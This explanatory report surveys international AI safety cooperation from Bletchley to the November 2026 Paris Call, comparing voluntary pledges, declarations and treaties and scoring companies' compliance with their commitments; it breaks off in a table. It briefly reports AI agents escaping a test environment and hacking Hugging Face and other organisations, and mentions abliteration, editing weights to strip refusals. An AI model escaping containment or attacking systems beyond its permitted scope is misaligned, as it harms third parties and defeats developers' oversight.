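# International cooperation on AI safety and the limits of voluntary commitments

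## Who coordinates on AI safety, and what makes a commitment voluntary

International cooperation on AI safety is the attempt by governments, companies and researchers in different countries to agree on how developers should build, test and release frontier AI, and on what everyone should do when a system goes wrong. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. This effort took its present shape in 2023, when a group of companies gave the White House safety pledges and the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. Many declarations, pledges and codes have followed.

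Almost all of them are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises by a company or a state that no court or regulator can enforce as such. A binding agreement is a treaty or law that creates legal duties, whether or not anyone enforces them well.

### The parties

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and most are American. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord of September 2026, a list of voluntary safety practices, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Nvidia, which sells chips to much of the industry, also signed. Microsoft, France's Mistral AI, Canada's Cohere and Chinese firms such as Z.ai build general-purpose models too.

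The hardware is concentrated in even fewer places. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's figures for the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers: the United States has roughly 75% of their computing power and China 15%. An agreement without those two countries therefore misses about 90% of that capacity, and their governments disagree about how to cooperate. At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator and wanted cooperation to centre on sharing best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulatory frameworks and cross-border emergency response, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China is also founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have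 signed the agreement to establish it.

Britain, France, Canada, Finland and Norway have far less hardware but convene many of the meetings. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt an AI compact at its Manchester summit in November 2027. He conceded that the world could not wait that long to act, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

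Most countries neither build frontier models nor host the companies that do. When the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion of AI before, Secretary-General António Guterres said in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). They have little capacity to handle an accident. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* cites a World Development Report count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. These governments also have different priorities. In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, Tanner and colleagues note, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A safety deal that offers poorer countries no computing power or expertise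 may not interest them much.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI reached voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

The UN has the widest membership of any international body and now runs the Global Dialogue and a 40-member scientific panel. The panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations in their first report, arguing that recommendations would politicise its evidence. The G7 group of rich democracies and the 46-member Council of Europe have each produced their own instruments.

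Researchers and civil groups have no authority over anyone's AI models, but they can evaluate, criticise and propose thresholds, and some sign voluntary commitments. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), the research organisation LawZero, the non-profit SaferAI and the French institute Ifri signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026. This makes the Paris Call a multi-stakeholder initiative, meaning that governments, companies and researchers or civil groups all take part. In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter, researchers and public figures go further by urging governments to agree on prohibitions with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

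### Why coordinate, and why it is difficult

The first reason to coordinate is that harm crosses borders. At a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. Barbados cannot inspect a laboratory in California, but it can set conditions when it buys, or seek an agreement with the government that has power over the laboratory. Larger states have a milder version of the same problem. In the Paris Call, whose text appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

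The second reason is that whoever is cautious bears the full burden of it, while everyone shares the benefit. Suppose four people share a flat, and each would give up half an hour of effort to have the kitchen cleaned. Cleaning takes one person an hour and produces two hours' worth of benefit, but the cleaner gets only half an hour's worth. Each of them does best if somebody else cleans. If all four wait for that, the kitchen stays dirty and they are all worse off than if they had taken turns. Economists call this kind of waiting free riding. In AI safety, it means benefiting from others' restraint without showing restraint oneself.

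Suppose a developer delays a model's release for three months to test whether it would help an amateur make a pathogen. The developer pays for the tests and loses three months of sales. If the tests prevent an outbreak, everyone benefits, including a rival that tested nothing. The rival may also win the customers who did not want to wait. If it then releases an equally capable model without testing it, the first developer's delay will have done very little to protect the public. A developer willing to wait therefore has reason to ask for a promise that also covers its competitors.

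Governments face a similar calculation about their own industries. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes Guterres warning of a "race to the bottom on AI safety". French President Emmanuel Macron, who convened the Paris Call, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that a global race to develop frontier models had already begun and that France intended to take part, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

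The problem is less severe than the kitchen example suggests, because a company whose model does serious damage can expect lawsuits and lost customers, so it gets some of the benefit of its own caution. The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) notes that Anthropic's stock market prospectus lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that escape human control among the risks. Governments can also refuse to sign for reasons other than free riding. President Trump told the same General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He was objecting to who would hold the power, and that objection might well remain even if caution cost nothing.

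### From declaration to treaty

The instruments differ in who can complain about a breach and in what happens next.

A declaration is a joint statement of aims, usually by governments. No office handles complaints that a signatory has ignored it, and the usual result is some embarrassment. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 22 leaders endorsed in September 2026, is a declaration. It creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Declarations on "AI security" need a closer reading because the phrase has two meanings. The United States stayed out of the Paris Call but a week later signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is about protecting AI technology and its supply chains.

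In a company pledge, firms promise to do particular things. The best-known example is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), under which developers promised, among other things, to publish frontier safety frameworks. In these documents, a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Employees, customers, journalists and the government that collected the pledge can all object to a breach, but none of them can legally require the company to keep its promise. The company may lose reputation or contracts. Occasionally a regulator may treat a false public statement as deception under ordinary consumer law, but the offence is then the deception rather than the breach of the pledge.

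A code with reporting adds a public record of what companies say they do. Under the G7's Hiroshima Process, companies answer a standard set of questions about how they follow a code of conduct, and the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, publishes the answers. Outsiders can therefore point to missing or evasive answers, but nobody rules on their complaints, and political attention comes and goes. The G7 updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues observe that the leaders' summit texts a month later did not mention the process.

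The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a borderline case of a voluntary commitment. Companies choose whether to sign it, but following it is one way to show that they meet their legal duties under the AI Act. Businesses that build products on a model can lodge a complaint with the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can fine a model's developer for breaking the Act, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company that refuses to sign the code, or later abandons it, must still meet the Act's requirements.

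Under a treaty, the party that can complain is normally another state that has joined, and the text determines what follows: talks, arbitration, the loss of some benefit, or very little. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the first legally binding international treaty in the field. It had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but signatories must still ratify it. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows no ratification by either, while the EU ratified in May 2026. The convention also has a minimum participation clause, which means it takes effect only once enough parties have joined. It requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL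 AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. Such a treaty binds states, and it affects companies through whatever national laws those states then pass.

This ranking runs from weak to strong legal force, which is an imperfect guide to effect. For example, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, is an official legal act, but it sets up a voluntary scheme. Developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

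### Four questions to ask of any promise

Because the legal label determines so little, it helps to ask separately whether a promise is precise, who has joined it, whether anyone can check that it is kept, and what happens if someone breaks it.

A promise is precise if two honest readers would agree on whether somebody had broken it. In the Paris Call, developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a company that turned evaluators away could reply that evaluation was not appropriate in that case. The signatories also promise to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format, which is easier to hold them to, although somebody still has to decide which findings are sensitive.

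Membership changes, so a count needs a date. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 10 November that six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call. The Dutch government's copy of the same date lists nine governments and nine companies. By 23 November, Macron was speaking of 18 leaders of countries and 11 of AI companies. The absentees are more informative than the totals, and on 10 November they included the United States, China, Google and Meta. Broad wording can attract many signatories without attracting the parties that matter most. In February 2025, 58 countries, including China, signed a statement in Paris for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but the United States and Britain did not (The Brussels Times, *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*, 2025).

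Verification is how parties check that the others are keeping their promises. Some promises are easy to check. For example, anyone can see whether a company has published a document. Promises about what happens inside a data centre are harder to check. A pledge to warn other governments before any training run above a stated size would be precise, but nearly worthless if no outsider could measure the run. An independent evaluator, a body outside the developer with access to test a model or inspect safety practice, may help in such cases. The detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery by the other parties, determines how long a party can benefit from cheating.

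For most of the promises made in the past three years, the only penalty for a breach is damage to reputation. The French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks a means of enforcement, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the official communiqué. Two leaders at the Barbados summit proposed using access to markets instead. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they may sell in a market, and Mottley wanted a right to cut off a model in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale". Either idea could penalize a breach without a global regulator. The severity of the penalty would depend on how much the developer wanted that particular market, and Barbados is a small market.

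The main initiatives from 2023 to November 2026 are these, with participants as they stood at the launch.

| Date | Initiative | Participants | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven US companies | Company pledge |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima Process code of conduct | G7 governments | Code; reporting came later |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Declaration |
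| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | 16 companies | Company pledge |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention opens for signature | States and the EU | Treaty |
| February 2025 | Paris AI Action Summit statement | 58 countries | Declaration |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Model developers | Law-backed code |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Governments and companies | Summit |
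| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | US government, willing developers | Voluntary access scheme |
| July 2026 | First UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | 193 UN member states | Forum |
| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries | Founding agreement |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 22 leaders | Declaration |
| 24 September 2026 | Trump–Xi talks, with AI on the agenda | United States and China | Bilateral talks |
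| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | Six US companies | Company pledge |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six countries, ten companies, civil groups | Joint declaration |
| 16 November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | United States and nine other countries | Declaration |
| 23 November 2026 | Bridgetown Call to Action | Summit of the UN and Barbados | Call to action |

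## What governments have agreed, from Bletchley to the Paris Call

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 contains few promises, and governments still refer to it mainly because of who signed it: the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU. They agreed that substantial risks might arise from deliberate misuse of AI or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as quoted in Transformer's *Leaked*. The quoted phrase refers to a system that pursues something its makers did not want.

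The firmest commitment was for each country to build its own "risk-based policies". A government that already had any AI policy could claim to have met this commitment when it signed. The signatories planned to meet again in 2024, but they set no other deadline and appointed nobody to check compliance.

### From safety to opportunity

Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024 and produced two texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, which listed innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement. China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

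In their statement, the ministers made the most precise promise of the early summits, which was that governments would identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations". One such threshold might be the ability to guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The ministers also stated "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France, nine months later. This gave them a deadline, but an ambition was easier to abandon than an obligation would have been.

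Governments dropped their commitment to propose thresholds. Neither the draft Paris summit statement dated 30 January 2025, which Transformer obtained, nor the final text contained thresholds or a plan for developing them. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks from AI as "science fiction". Nobody was responsible for asking for the proposals, so no minister had to explain why they were missing.

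France instead offered the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Like the earlier summit texts, it covers only civil uses of AI. It lists safety as one subject for "global reflection", alongside sustainable development, innovation and international law, according to the copy distributed by CNW (2025), a press-release service. It is more concrete on energy and work. The participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

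Fifty-eight countries signed the statement, about twice as many as at Bletchley, but the United States and Britain did not. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had expected this. He told Transformer that the draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing, that signing it would not be in the new US administration's interests, and that if the US declined, Britain should consider declining too. BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* took the split as a sign that Western countries disagreed about how tightly to regulate AI. That reading is doubtful because the statement would not have regulated anything. The United States was not asking for more safety either. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity.

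The next host, India, called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and the signatories included both the United States and China, as they had at Bletchley. They could agree partly because the declaration consisted of broad aims and voluntary initiatives and emphasized access to AI and its economic benefits. By then, the summits had mostly moved away from AI safety, the main subject at Bletchley.

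### Evian, the UN and the summer of 2026

On 17 June 2026, political leaders met the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian. The G7 includes the United States but not China, so it could in principle coordinate most of the leading developers without resolving US-Chinese rivalry. The leaders' texts omitted the Hiroshima Process, but ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the gathering that produced the Paris Call as a continuation of the contacts made at the meeting.

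By contrast, the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July, was open to every member state. But the Dialogue is a forum, so countries that attend make no commitments they could later breach and face no deadlines.

A series of accidents followed. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for developers. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests. In September, several technology leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, called for slower development, as The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Governments had focused on AI's opportunities for 18 months, and these events gave them a concrete reason to return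 to safety.

The Security Council took up the subject on 23 September, and heads of AI companies pressed it for global rules. Unlike a summit, the Council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. A binding resolution looks unlikely as long as the two countries disagree about whether global rules are desirable.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

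Two days before the Council met, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement at the General Assembly. The official list, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which probably explains why Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The list includes Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

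The leaders make three requests, each to a different group. They ask companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. A company's own protocol binds its staff only until the company changes it, so testing would be mandatory in the ordinary sense only if legislatures required it. The leaders do not commit to proposing such laws.

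They want governments and regional organisations to adopt common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They add that countries in all regions should have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Poorer countries had raised this concern before the Global Dialogue, and its inclusion may help explain why Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan joined a text about frontier models that other countries build.

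The leaders' most ambitious request is that UN member states "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together once AI models cross certain capability thresholds. Before it could call such a meeting, states would have to agree on the thresholds, somebody would then have to measure the models, and developers or their governments would have to disclose the results. The leaders do not propose giving the institution the power to stop a training run or a release.

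In Seoul, 28 months earlier, governments had agreed to propose thresholds. The leaders returned to the idea but proposed no thresholds and set no new date for doing so. Still, they asked for more than any summit since Seoul had, including mandatory testing and a body able to help with verification, both of which would limit what companies can do. This was easier to ask for because none of the companies had to sign, and because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all based in a country that did not sign.

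### Who signed the Paris Call

At President Macron's meeting on 9 November, governments and companies put their names to the same text. Official copies disagree about which ones. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups:

- Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands
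- Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri

A day later, the Dutch government's list added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out Sakana AI and the civil society groups. Late signatures could explain the extra governments, since the list was still open according to the Canadian page, but they don't explain why Sakana AI is missing. The Dutch government may also have confused attending with signing, because the nine governments it listed are exactly France and the eight whose leaders attended, according to the French presidency. Japan probably did sign, since Global News also counted it among the first governments to endorse the text.

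Stanciuc reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, although the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by the time of the first reports. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* noted that no official EU representative took part, although the EU sets common rules for 27 countries. Only five of the 20 countries behind the Call for Control appear on either list. Germany, Spain, Singapore and Australia had asked companies for mandatory testing in September but were absent from a text that companies would sign in November.

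The copies differ in wording too. In the version on the French presidency's website, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Dutch copy has the same wording, but the Canadian copy lacks "verification". Whichever version is authoritative, the word does not appear in the three commitments that follow.

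### The three commitments, clause by clause

Those commitments concern evaluation, responsibility and early warning. How much each signatory has promised depends on the verb in each clause, and the verbs differ a good deal.

| Commitment | Who | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Everyone | "committed to establishing" | A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks |
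| Evaluation | Everyone | "agree to publish" | Non-sensitive test findings in a standard format, with a shared public repository |
| Responsibility | Everyone | "commit to ensure" | Strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Responsibility | Governments | "recognize the need" | Laws that settle who answers for large-scale damage, including across borders |
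| Responsibility | Developers | "commit to disclose" | Capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models |
| Responsibility | Developers | "where appropriate" | Support for evaluation by qualified outsiders |
| Responsibility | Developers | "commit to implement" | Mechanisms for shutting down models within their control |
| Responsibility | Developers | "acknowledge" | The risk that others remove a model's safeguards |
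| Responsibility | Developers | "committed to working on" | Internal governance with independent oversight |
| Early warning | Everyone | "recognize the value" | Common incident categories and timely sharing of information |
| Early warning | Everyone | "exploring whether" | A possible cooperation mechanism |
| Early warning | Governments | "commit to offer" | Confidential channels for whistleblowers |

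The evaluation framework would focus particularly on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over a model. The signatories expect an existing network of government testing bodies to help make results comparable between countries. The repository could hold stress test results and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Global News suggested that the standard format might be clearer than the cryptic warnings companies often issue about their own models.

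All this could be useful to researchers and smaller governments. But the framework has no deadline and the repository has no host. The signatories also set no shared limits on risk, so two companies could run the same test, publish the same alarming score in the same format, and make opposite decisions about releasing their models without violating the Call.

The strongest wording on responsibility is the promise of "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". Its requirements depend on where a company operates, because national authorities must first set or recognise the standards. The EU has the AI Act. The United States has not signed, and its executive order of June 2026 rules out a licensing requirement, so an American developer may have few federal standards to meet.

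In the clause on damages, policymakers only "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible when an AI system causes large-scale harm. This is weaker than some of the reporting suggested; ABC Color wrote that they had committed to clarifying it. Part of the stated purpose is to give companies "legal certainty for their economic development". A bank in Barbados that lost money to a foreign AI agent would gain nothing from this clause until some government legislated.

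Developers promise without qualification to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, but they attach two conditions to their promise to support independent evaluation. The support must be "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The second condition means that a developer that currently gives outsiders very limited access can keep its promise without giving them more. In September, leaders had asked companies for mandatory testing and sufficient access. Seven weeks later, with companies among the signatories, the terms were considerably weaker.

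The promise on shutdown mechanisms is more substantial because it extends to training and internal use. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, before any public release, so a promise limited to released products would not have covered it. Hugging Face and OpenAI both signed. However, developers promise to have a means of stopping a model without stating when they would use it. The promise also covers only operations "within their control", and once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can run a copy that the company cannot switch off.

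People with the weights can also edit them so that the model stops refusing harmful requests, a technique known as abliteration. Developers only "acknowledge" this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models. Several of the companies that signed, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, publish open models, and Macron might have lost their signatures if the clause had been firmer.

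Developers recognise that their companies need continuous risk management, monitoring for new capabilities and reporting lines that protect researchers. They are "committed to working on" a governance structure with clear responsibilities and independent oversight, but a company could work on one for years without putting it in place.

The early-warning clauses are the most cautious, which is odd given that the summer's incidents had prompted the meeting. The signatories agree that rapid alert systems are essential, but they undertake only to recognise the value of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what its scope could be. The clauses do not say who must warn whom or how quickly, so a company whose agents had just broken into somebody else's computers would have no deadline under the Paris Call for telling anyone.

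The clause on whistleblowers is firmer. Governments "commit to offer" secure and confidential channels through which employees can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Anyone can check in a year whether Norway or Canada has opened such a channel. Protecting the people who use it is harder, because a confidential channel does not stop an employer from dismissing them. That requires employment law, and staff in San Francisco would need protection under American law.

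### Was it right to start without legal force?

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he had "nothing against anything in the statement", but he objected that nobody would follow it up. He argued that the promises would never work without regulators, "because it hasn't worked before". CeSIA made a similar complaint about enforcement.

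French officials have defended the Call mostly by pointing to who took part. According to the Élysée, as ABC Color reports, it is the first declaration to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. This gives the organisers too much credit, because 16 companies had already made safety pledges to the British and South Korean governments in Seoul. Macron did get companies and governments to sign one text, with duties for both. The signatories say they are laying "the necessary foundations" and agree that a clear and predictable regulatory framework is needed, so they present the Call as preparation for rules rather than a replacement for them.

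That suggests a reasonable case for starting with a non-binding text, although the organisers have not spelled it out. Companies cannot join treaties, and parliaments take years to ratify them. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews, and she might not have joined a text that prescribed one. Bessent also seems more likely to attend a discussion than a treaty negotiation.

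But Martin-Bariteau's criticism still holds, because much of what he found missing would not have needed a treaty. The signatories could have named an office to run the repository and set a date for its opening. They could have agreed to publish a progress report after a year, or to notify each other of serious incidents within a fixed number of days. A voluntary text can include all of these terms, which would make it much easier to see who had stopped cooperating.

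Safety has returned to governments' agenda without displacing their interest in AI's opportunities, and it is also unclear how much priority they give it. Four days after the Paris Call, EU leaders held their first summit devoted to AI, in Dublin, where they argued for faster adoption while continuing to contain the risks. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission and a signatory of the Call for Control, said Europe needed at least 500 billion euros for its technological sovereignty. Speaking about investment afterwards, Macron said "We have no time to lose", according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026).

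Britain has gone further in returning to Bletchley's focus on safety. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited a letter in which the country's AI Security Institute warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported. He wants the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, which would rest on four principles set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve science and medicine and be kept out of the hands of bad actors.

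Most of this overlaps with the Paris Call. The G20 would add the membership that Paris lacked, because both the United States and China belong to it. Burnham also said the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

### A binding treaty by comparison

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI has the legal force that critics of the Paris Call want. Each party must ensure that its public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must have a system for assessing and reducing risks, and give people a remedy when an AI system violates their rights. It must also set up domestic oversight. Finally, it must report regularly to the other parties on what it has done, and no summit declaration includes a similar duty.

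The convention's exemptions exclude much of what matters for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. For private companies, a party may either apply the convention's duties directly or take "other appropriate measures", which gives it wide discretion. The convention also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

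The treaty's research exemption matters most here, because a frontier developer's model may spend months in training and internal use before its release. Lawyers could argue that a test in which AI agents hack another company falls within the exception to that exemption, so the treaty would cover it. An uneventful training run for a dangerous model would remain exempt. The binding treaty mostly does not cover this stage, whereas the voluntary Paris Call explicitly does, with its promise of shutdown mechanisms during training.

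The convention has also been slow. The Council of Europe adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden. Canada and Japan signed on the margins of the Paris summit, but neither appears to have ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU has ratified it, but counts only towards the total of five because it is not a member of the Council.

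## How far companies have kept their published promises

The Paris Call is only weeks old, too recent to audit, but several companies that signed it had already made safety promises. The first were eight voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to the White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them that September, and Apple in July 2024.

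### Eight promises to the White House

The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any released at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company slightly behind the leaders could argue that its models were not covered. In September the White House changed the threshold to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best model, which largely removed that argument.

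Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on what they had published about their own conduct by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 52% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Average scores also varied widely across the eight commitments.

| What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
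|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities, with outside help | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with governments and each other | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark or trace AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report capabilities, limitations and risks publicly | 7 | 64% |
| Research societal risks, advance privacy and protect children | 4 | 55% |
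| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

To get these numbers, the researchers split the commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the pledge. A company earned one point for an indicator if its own publications showed that it had done what the phrase described, and zero if not. For example, the companies had promised to publish "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". Amazon described several kinds of red-teaming in the technical report on its Nova models but left out the results, so it got zero. Anthropic published red-teaming results for Claude 3.5 and got one. Amazon scored 20 out of 30 overall, or 67%.

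Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the pledge's vague wording. For instance, companies promised to work on "protecting children" without saying how. Meta earned the point for this promise because it partners with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

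The 92% score for marking AI-made content overstates how well companies did, because those that make no audio or image models received the points automatically. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

The 17% average for protecting model weights may be too harsh. Eleven companies scored zero, but some of them hardly train models of their own and have little to protect. Companies also have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators, so companies can evidently publish something. A single company's score can also shift the average by several points. A preprint of the paper gives Palantir all three points in its score table, which raises the average to 23%, but lists it among the companies with zero in the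 text.

The result for red-teaming is probably more worrying. Only seven of the 16 companies documented internal red-teaming that met the standard, and only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests in all the risk areas the pledge names. One of those areas is whether a model can copy itself. A year after the first companies signed, Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

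### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. The two extra months can't explain much of the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before they were scored. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better.

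Inflection's score supports that view. It was among the first to sign but got only 37%, below the average for the September group. The other six early signatories, which averaged 74%, all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Membership itself counted as evidence for two indicators on information sharing, but those two points out of 30 explain at most 7 of the 34 percentage points between members and all other signatories. The members also include the largest developers of frontier models, which publish long technical reports containing much of what the researchers were looking for.

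Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who rates AI companies' safety efforts, told Transformer in 2024 that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often with weak measures. He said the promise to reward outsiders for finding flaws was so vague that even a programme excluding many problems with the models "arguably complies". He also complained that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, using evidence from up to five months later, gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment. OpenAI may have widened its programme in the meantime, or the scorers may have been more lenient.

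### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are easier to check, because each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the French summit in February 2025. Each also promised to set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable. In the extreme, companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, according to the UK government's text.

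01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia later joined the original 16 companies. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, has kept a list of which companies published which safety policies. The table combines the December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* with earlier versions.

| Framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published before the pledge | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
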